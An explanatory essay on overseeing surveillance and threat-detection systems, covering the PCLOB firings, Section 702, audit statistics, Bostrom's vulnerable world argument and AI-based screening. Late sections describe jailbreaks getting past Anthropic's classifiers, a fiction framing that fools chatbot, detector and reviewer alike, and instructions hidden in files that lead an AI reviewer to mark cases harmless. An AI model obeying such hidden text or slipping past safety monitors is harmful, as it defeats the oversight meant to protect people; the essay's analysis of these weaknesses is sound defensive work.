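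In January 2025, President Donald Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued (Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). The removals left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the president had acted unlawfully in firing members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). He wrote that an unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The appeals court suspended his order while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2025). In July the full court declined to reconsider the suspension (MLex, *US appeals court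 denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025). In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in that case that presidents may fire members of independent agencies without restriction (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). The board's case was still open in November, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). Days later, a panel of that court considered removals at two small government boards, probably including this one (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

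Because of the delay, a victory now would not return Felten to the board. Under the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), he could have served until 29 January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

If the president can dismiss the members of an oversight body at will, the members can still find misuse by junior staff, which the president may also want to stop, but they are much less likely to challenge a programme that the White House supports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected from this pressure because it works for Congress and the law gives the president no power to dismiss its head.

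### Section 702 reaches its end date

In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years. An end date makes lawmakers reconsider a power even if they would rather not, and gives critics a chance to demand changes. The 2024 renewal added the rule on prior approval, the audit of every search for an American, and the inspector general's review. Congress might have passed none of these if the power had been permanent.

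In 2026, the White House wanted the law renewed without changes. Lawmakers who wanted a warrant requirement blocked that renewal in April, and Congress extended the law for ten days, then later until 12 June. By that day, attempts to pass another temporary extension had failed amid opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

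But collection did not have to stop on that date, because the law allows it to continue until the surveillance court's yearly authorisation runs out, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Companies still had to hand over messages, although some lawmakers feared that a company might refuse and go to court. This makes the end date less disruptive, but also less of a threat to an agency that refuses to change.

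McDaniel also reports the government's estimate that Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. If so, few lawmakers will want to be responsible for ending it, and the agencies know that. An end date probably works best when lawmakers can attach moderate conditions to renewal, because a threat to abolish the whole power is hard to believe. It also helps if lawmakers can read the evidence before they vote. In April 2026, the court's latest opinion on the filtering tools was still classified while Congress debated the renewal.

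### What an audit can show

Inspectors often recheck a sample of closed files. This is a good way to find common faults but a very poor way to tell whether reviewers are missing attackers.

Suppose that reviewers have dismissed 50,000 alarms. Inspectors choose 3,000 at random, re-examine them and find no real threat. If a share *p* of the dismissed alarms were real, the probability of finding none in 3,000 would be

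(1 − *p*)^3,000

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this comes to 5%, so the inspectors can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of files.) At that rate, 50,000 dismissed alarms would include 50 real threats.

The country in the earlier screening example had only 50 attackers, so an audit of 3,000 files that found no errors would barely rule out that the reviewers had dismissed all 50.

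The next table shows how likely the audit is to find at least one attacker.

| Attackers among the 50,000 dismissed alarms | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 25 | 79% |
| 50 | 95% |

If reviewers missed ten attackers, a fifth of the total, the audit would more often than not find none of them. Inspectors would have to read about 13,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At half an hour per file, that would take 6,500 hours, compared with 1,500 for the smaller audit.

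All this assumes that inspectors recognise every attacker whose file they open, but they see the same file that misled the first reviewer. If they recognise only 70% of the attackers, the limit rises from 50 missed threats to about 71. Inspectors recognise more attackers if they have new evidence, such as police records from the months after a reviewer closed the case.

The software usually gives each alarm a score, and a missed attacker is more likely to have a high one, so the inspectors can also choose files from among the high scores. Suppose eight of the ten missed attackers are in the 6,000 highest-scoring files. An audit of 3,000 of those files, chosen at random, would find at least one of the eight more than 99% of the time. The inspectors could not use this sample to estimate the rate for all 50,000 files, so they should also take some at random from the full set.

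Invented cases, like the test images at airports, are a far more efficient way to measure how many threats reviewers miss. If inspectors hid 100 invented cases in the queue and reviewers dismissed 20, the reviewers' true miss rate for such cases would probably be between 13% and 29%. The estimate's accuracy for real threats depends on how realistic the invented cases are, since real attackers may be harder to spot.

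An ordinary audit is much better at finding frequent problems than rare ones. If reviewers closed 5% of files without opening them, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 150 such files. If one reviewer dismissed people with foreign names more readily than others, a few hundred files might be enough to show it.

### The figures an overseer should demand

An overseer needs figures on missed threats, false alarms and staff conduct. An agency that reports only one of these can improve that figure by letting the others get worse.

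| Figure | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|
| Cases examined, alarms raised, and every change to the threshold, with the name of whoever approved it | Whether a change in alarms came from the world or from the settings |
| Share of alarms that each reviewer passes on, and the time spent on each | Rubber-stamping, overwork and personal bias |
| What the police or other authorities found in a random sample of referrals | Precision |
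| Share of invented threats that the software and the reviewers each missed | Where a real attacker would probably slip through |
| Known attackers who were in the data, and what happened to their alarms | Actual misses |
| Staff searches, the share with no valid reason, and a list of every tool that can reach the data | Private misuse, carelessness and searches that leave no log |
| Complaints, corrections and the average time to correct an error | Whether appeals work |
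| Vacancies in the audit office, and the number of files it re-examined | Whether anyone is checking |

The overseer should collect some of these figures directly. The FBI undercounted its own searches because it did not treat some of them as searches, and nobody could have discovered that from the count. An inspector with a technician and full access to the computers could have listed every program that read the data and compared the list with the logs.

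Most of the totals can be made public without helping an attacker, but the exact threshold and the design of the invented cases should stay with the inspectors, a court or a legislative committee.

An overseer should look closely at any stage where people forward almost every alarm or almost none. Officials were right to dismiss all 149 BioWatch alarms, while officers in Xinjiang detained or put under surveillance nearly everyone they could reach. The rate alone doesn't show whether anyone was judging the evidence in either case, so the overseer has to read some of the files.

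## Could such a system run without people?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most far-reaching proposal for monitoring against mass-casualty attacks, an imagined system that would cover everyone on Earth. Software would do nearly all of the watching, but people would still decide what to do about each alarm.

### Bostrom's argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for useful technologies, or grey, for those that do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A nuclear bomb actually requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched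 uranium, both very hard to make, but physicists did not know that when they first thought of a chain reaction.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that advancing technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world's political order changes a great deal. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He sees three weaknesses in the present order: states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, countries can't reliably cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

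Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easily made weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and it is the base rate in the earlier example of a country that screens 50 million people. Other remedies would probably fail. Somebody would rediscover a method that was kept secret, and the materials might be as common as glass and so too hard to restrict. Persuasion would help little, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need thousands of users to devastate civilisation or only one. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. States would therefore have to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who began to prepare an attack.

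In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the video and sound as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" (both names are deliberately Orwellian) watches and listens. The officer may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

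Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was below 1% only if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries. The officers' total pay would depend on the false-alarm rate. If the software flagged each person once a month and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the world would need about 8.6 million officers. At $30,000 each, their pay would be about a quarter of the budget.

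In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The software would send an anonymised clip to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would receive the full version if at least ten of them wanted an investigation. If each citizen had a 5% chance of suspecting a harmless person, ten or more would do so about 3% of the time. If each had a 20% chance of recognising a real threat, the panel would pass it on more than 99% of the time. These figures assume the citizens make their mistakes independently, which may not hold because they would all watch the same clip. Each vote would also take a hundred times as much labour as a review by a single officer.

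Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people more guarded and conventional. Even a system that a government built but left on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He also thinks waiting is dangerous, because the system would take years to build and the world might have only days or hours of warning. He offers the argument as one reason for more surveillance but does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against.

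### Objections to watching everyone

Some critics, including the physicist Michael Nielsen, accept much of the hypothesis but doubt the remedy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) says that cheap and simple "recipes for ruin" may exist, and notes that an American admiral with expertise in explosives insisted the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen suspects there are other ways to respond, but he also asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting people's freedoms. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

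The American experience with Section 702 makes that hope look too optimistic. A court, inspectors and Congress all oversaw the FBI's searches, but FBI staff still made hundreds of thousands of improper ones.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, rather like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. If this worked, governments could watch a few laboratories instead of everyone. But a good map would also help anyone who wanted to use one of these technologies, and Bostrom notes that even risk assessment can spread dangerous information.

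Ćirković also argues that repression helps create the people who would destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The example is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how common such people are. If Bostrom is right that halving their number would barely reduce the risk from a black ball, doubling it probably wouldn't increase the risk much either. For shootings and bombings, though, twice as many attackers could mean about twice as many deaths. The objection is therefore stronger against using mass surveillance to prevent ordinary attacks than against the use Bostrom had in mind.

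Another objection is that vaccines, better masks or stronger buildings could protect people without surveillance. Bostrom can reply that a weapon with a cheap and adequate defence is not a black ball. That is true by definition, but it does not help a government that has to decide now whether to build the system or the defences. Bostrom suggests it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and closer checks on buyers of biotechnology supplies.

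### Why take people out?

People are often bad at monitoring. In *Unblinking Eyes*, the philosopher Kevin Macnish (2012) compares closed-circuit cameras run by people, by software and by both. He reports that eight operators in Glasgow were responsible for 420 screens in 2007. With that many screens, operators must choose whom to follow, and they may choose badly. In a British study from the 1990s, 39% of the people whom operators singled out were teenagers, though teenagers made up less than 15% of the population. Among those singled out for no obvious reason, 65% were teenagers. Macnish cautions that the study covered only 25 operators at three sites and was already old.

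An American airport programme had officers look for signs of fear or deception in passengers' faces and behaviour. From 2004 to 2008 they observed an estimated 2 billion people.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Extra screening | 151,943 |
| Interview | 14,104 |
| Arrest | 1,083 |
| Arrest for terrorism | 0 |

At least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots passed through the participating airports, and the officers caught none of them. Macnish points out that this is a failure only if the programme was supposed to catch any terrorist who flew. A terrorist flying to visit his mother may have nothing to hide that day. Even so, the officers interviewed about 13,000 people who were not arrested, and they are not known to have prevented any attack.

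Software can monitor every camera without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. It can also act in seconds, which a human reviewer could not have done in the Florida State University case.

Replacing human reviewers with software would also remove the risk that they gossip, take bribes or, as some NSA employees did, look up former girlfriends. But engineers and administrators could still reach the data, and misuse might be harder to notice with fewer colleagues around.

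Another argument is that a machine may intrude less than a person. An explosives detector that raises no alarm reveals almost nothing about what is in a traveller's suitcase, whereas a guard who searches the case sees everything in it. This argument is convincing as long as the system discards what it collects about innocent people, because someone can look at stored recordings later. People may also censor themselves even when no person is watching, because they fear what would happen if the software misunderstood them.

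### Searching without exposing the innocent

Computer scientists have tried to define such protection precisely. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, studied a common method of finding terrorists. An agency investigates the contacts of a known suspect, then the contacts of anyone it confirms as a terrorist. Even if the agency acts only against confirmed terrorists, its actions can reveal something about innocent people. Suppose Alice is the only link between two terrorist cells. If the police arrest one cell and then the other, an observer might guess that she knows people in both.

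Their search first works through all the contacts of the terrorists it has confirmed. Once it has exhausted one cell, it ranks everyone else by how close they are to the known terrorists, for example by the number of contacts they share. It then investigates people from the top of the list until it finds a new terrorist. The privacy-protecting version adds random noise to the scores at this step, so that Alice's contacts have little influence on who comes next. For any possible result of the search,

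probability with Alice's real contacts ≤ e^((*k* − 1)ε) × probability with any other contacts she might have had

Here *k* is the number of separate groups the search finds, and a smaller ε means more noise. The experiments used ε = 1/20. If a search found 14 groups, any given result would therefore be at most about 1.9 times as likely as if Alice had known quite different people.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on networks of 235,710 film actors and 956,043 scientific authors, marking some people in each as targets. The private search found almost as many targets as the ordinary one when most targets belonged to one large group, but it fell further behind when they were spread more evenly among several groups.

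The method assumes that an investigation always gives the right answer about a person and that nobody notices it. Real investigations are sometimes wrong and sometimes noticed, and deciding who is a terrorist is the hardest part of the job. Investigators also still look into the lives of innocent people. Kearns and colleagues call this "intrusion" and accept that their method can increase it in exchange for keeping people's contacts private. In a supplement, they mention the extreme case of an agency that secretly investigates everyone. It would protect those contacts perfectly, and so meet a strict mathematical standard of privacy, because it would never need to use them.

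*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) describes a wider set of tools for letting someone learn the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. Encryption can let a computer process records that its operator can't read. Other methods limit what the answer reveals, or prove that the data and the calculation are genuine. A passenger unit could in principle compare airline bookings with a police list and see only the names on both. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for his own system, which could operate only if several independent bodies agreed.

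Trask and colleagues say these tools are "not complete solutions". The tools can help show that an agency asked only the agreed question, but not that the question was good or the data accurate. For example, encryption would not have prevented the false matches in Germany's passenger data, and would have made them harder for a reviewer to spot.

### What people add

Macnish gives the example of software that treats bending down beside a car as a sign of theft, and so might flag someone tying a shoelace, stroking a dog or having a coughing fit. This was a serious problem in 2012, but current AI models can usually tell such actions apart. They are less reliable on facts that no camera shows, such as whether the car's owner asked a neighbour to check for a leak. A person can go and ask. Software can send a question too, if someone has given it a way to, but it may have no way to check the answer.

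People can also show mercy. An officer who finds that a frightened 15-year-old made a threat in anger may decide that a talk with the parents is enough. A designer could tell an AI model to be lenient, but would have to decide how lenient it should be in thousands of cases at once, without meeting the people involved.

Software also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 10,000 harmless people share an unusual habit, and one in ten human reviewers mistakes it for attack preparation. About 1,000 of those people will get a visit from the police. If a single model replaces all the reviewers, either all 10,000 get a visit or none do. A second opinion from the same model would not help the people it wrongly flagged. An attacker who found a way past the model could also reuse the method and share it with others.

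Macnish shows how such an error can enter a system by accident. One research project tried to recognise abandoned bags by working out from people's movements who was travelling together. But people move differently in different places. Pedestrians average 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada. Software based only on Western crowds might not recognise that people from elsewhere are travelling together, and so might wrongly flag their bags. However, a programmer could correct this everywhere at once, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of guards. An error that affects 10,000 people is also easier to notice than one made by a few reviewers.

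A person can distrust the system, as Petrov distrusted the new Soviet satellites, or refuse an unlawful order. A government that wants to round up its opponents needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may delay, resign or talk to a journalist. Officers in Xinjiang mostly complied, so this protection is unreliable, but full automation would remove it. Bostrom writes that a ruler whose AI police could suppress any resistance could kill much of the population without fearing a revolt, although he adds that the ruler would often have less reason to.

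### Which actions need a person?

The cost rule can be extended to show when a human reviewer is worth having. As before, p is the probability of a real threat, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. Suppose that a reviewer stops a share *s* of the false alarms and mistakenly stops a share *m* of the real ones, and that each review costs R. Adding the reviewer is better when

(1 − p) × *s* × F > R + p × *m* × M

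The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the harm from real threats that the reviewer dismisses. Attacks that succeed because the review takes too long also count towards *m*.

If the half hour spent on a review counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed attacker counts as 10,000, as in the earlier example. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, and the reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and 20% of the real ones, the right side comes to 3. The reviewer is then worth having if acting on a false alarm does more than about three times as much harm as losing half an hour of work. Refusing a harmless chatbot request usually does much less harm than that, and arresting an innocent person does far more.

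| Automatic action | Harm if the alarm is false | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one chatbot request | A few wasted minutes, sometimes delayed research | Yes, if the user can appeal |
| Hold an order for synthetic DNA | Some days of delay | Almost entirely |
| Lock a school's outer doors | Fear and inconvenience | Usually, but not if it traps people with an attacker |
| Close a user's account | Lost work and access | Mostly |
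| Send armed police | Fear, injury or death | No, only the arrest |
| Evacuate a hospital | Injury or death among frail patients | No |

An evacuation can kill people, even when it is ordered as a precaution. In 2011, dozens of patients died during or soon after the hurried evacuation of hospitals near the damaged nuclear plant at Fukushima. Officials who order an evacuation have to weigh that danger against the danger of staying, and the comparison depends on the weather, the roads and how ill the patients are.

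If a missed attack could destroy a city, M would be so large that even a few mistakes by reviewers might outweigh a very large number of wrongful arrests, and the formula would justify arresting everyone the software flagged, which is a disturbing result. Bostrom expects that after several great cities were lost, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is a good reason for legal limits that do not depend on anyone's estimate of M, because an official who wants more power can always raise that estimate by imagining a worse attack.

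### Requests that software already blocks

AI companies let software refuse dangerous requests about biology or hacking without human review. In early 2025, Anthropic described classifiers that check what users ask its model Claude and what Claude answers. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden help with weapons from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by about 24%. Determined people did better than the artificial attempts in a public challenge that February, when four participants got past every level.

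In January 2026, Anthropic described a cheaper, two-stage design. A simple check reads signals from inside the model during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. This design refused about 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. On a service with 2.5 billion queries a day, that rate would mean 1.25 million refusals a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the company would need about 26,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

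OpenAI has used a milder response to requests that might help with hacking. From February 2026, its software could redirect such requests from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to an older, less capable model. Security professionals could regain full access by proving their identity. A programmer flagged by mistake would get a worse answer instead of none.

Systems that refuse dangerous chatbot requests are well suited to full automation because a mistake usually does little harm and the user can try again or appeal. They also need to act before the answer reaches the user, and human reviewers couldn't do that at such a scale. But a refusal doesn't stop the person, who may try another chatbot or already have a gun. A person still has to decide whether the conversation is worrying enough to report.

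### AI models as reviewers

AI models can also review alarms that other software has raised. In the example of 50,000 false alarms and 50 attackers, suppose a model forwarded the files of 5% of the harmless people and 95% of the attackers to human reviewers. The reviewers would then have about 2,550 files to read instead of 50,000. About one file in 54 would belong to an attacker, compared with one in 1,000 before. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the reviewers would probably also become more accurate.

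This works only if the reviewing model does not share too many of the detector's mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were test questions, not alarms about attacks, so the overlap in a real monitoring system could be higher or lower.

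Shared mistakes matter most when a model looks for attackers the detector missed. If the detector missed ten attackers and the reviewing model had an independent 80% chance of recognising each, the reviewer would find about eight. If the same disguise worked on both models, the reviewer might find none. A company runs this risk particularly when it uses versions of one model as its chatbot, detector and reviewer, because a user who gets the chatbot to treat a plan as fiction may get the others to do the same.

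An agency can test both the detector and the reviewing model on the same set of invented attackers and count how many of the detector's misses the reviewer also misses. If the reviewer misses 20% of all the cases but 70% of those the detector missed, their errors are far from independent. Using a different company's model might reduce this overlap, but giving the reviewer different evidence would probably help more.

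An attacker can hide an instruction to classify the case as harmless in a message or file, and an AI reviewer may follow it. Human reviewers may believe a false story, but they don't usually follow instructions hidden in the material they review.

Keeping a person to check the AI reviewer's work won't necessarily correct its errors, since a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The agency would have to test them together.

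### Three kinds of separation

Some systems, such as those that block chatbot requests, can already run from moment to moment without people, but people make many choices before and after the software acts. For example, a camera system might detect a gun and lock a school's doors by itself. The school board decides to buy the system, and somebody chooses where to put the cameras, which can determine whether a gun ever comes into view. Engineers select the images used to train the software to recognize guns. Somebody sets the threshold for an alarm, decides that an alarm should lock the doors but not call armed police, and makes sure that pupils can still get out in a fire. After a false alarm, somebody decides whether to change the settings or switch the system off.

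An AI model could make some of these choices too. It could test different thresholds and recommend the one that would save the most lives for a given number of false alarms. But the choice also depends on how many false alarms a saved life is worth, which is a value judgement. If the board let the model make that judgement, the board would be choosing to accept the model's values. The board could withdraw that permission later, as long as someone was still checking the results.

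The more of the work a system does, the easier it is to judge some of its effects separately from its people. If a school's doors lock without anyone reviewing the alarm first, a test of the software also shows how often they will lock by mistake. But the test does not show whether teachers will know what to do when the doors lock, whether technicians will repair a broken camera, or whether anyone will listen to a pupil who complains.

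Responsibility does not pass to the machine in either case, because a program can't compensate an injured pupil or be punished. Full automation removes the reviewer, who might otherwise be blamed for a bad threshold or an impossible workload. Responsibility then falls more clearly on the people who approved the threshold and allowed the software to act alone, unless there are so many of them that each can blame the others. Before switching on such a system, an agency should name the person who approved those settings and the person who can turn it off.
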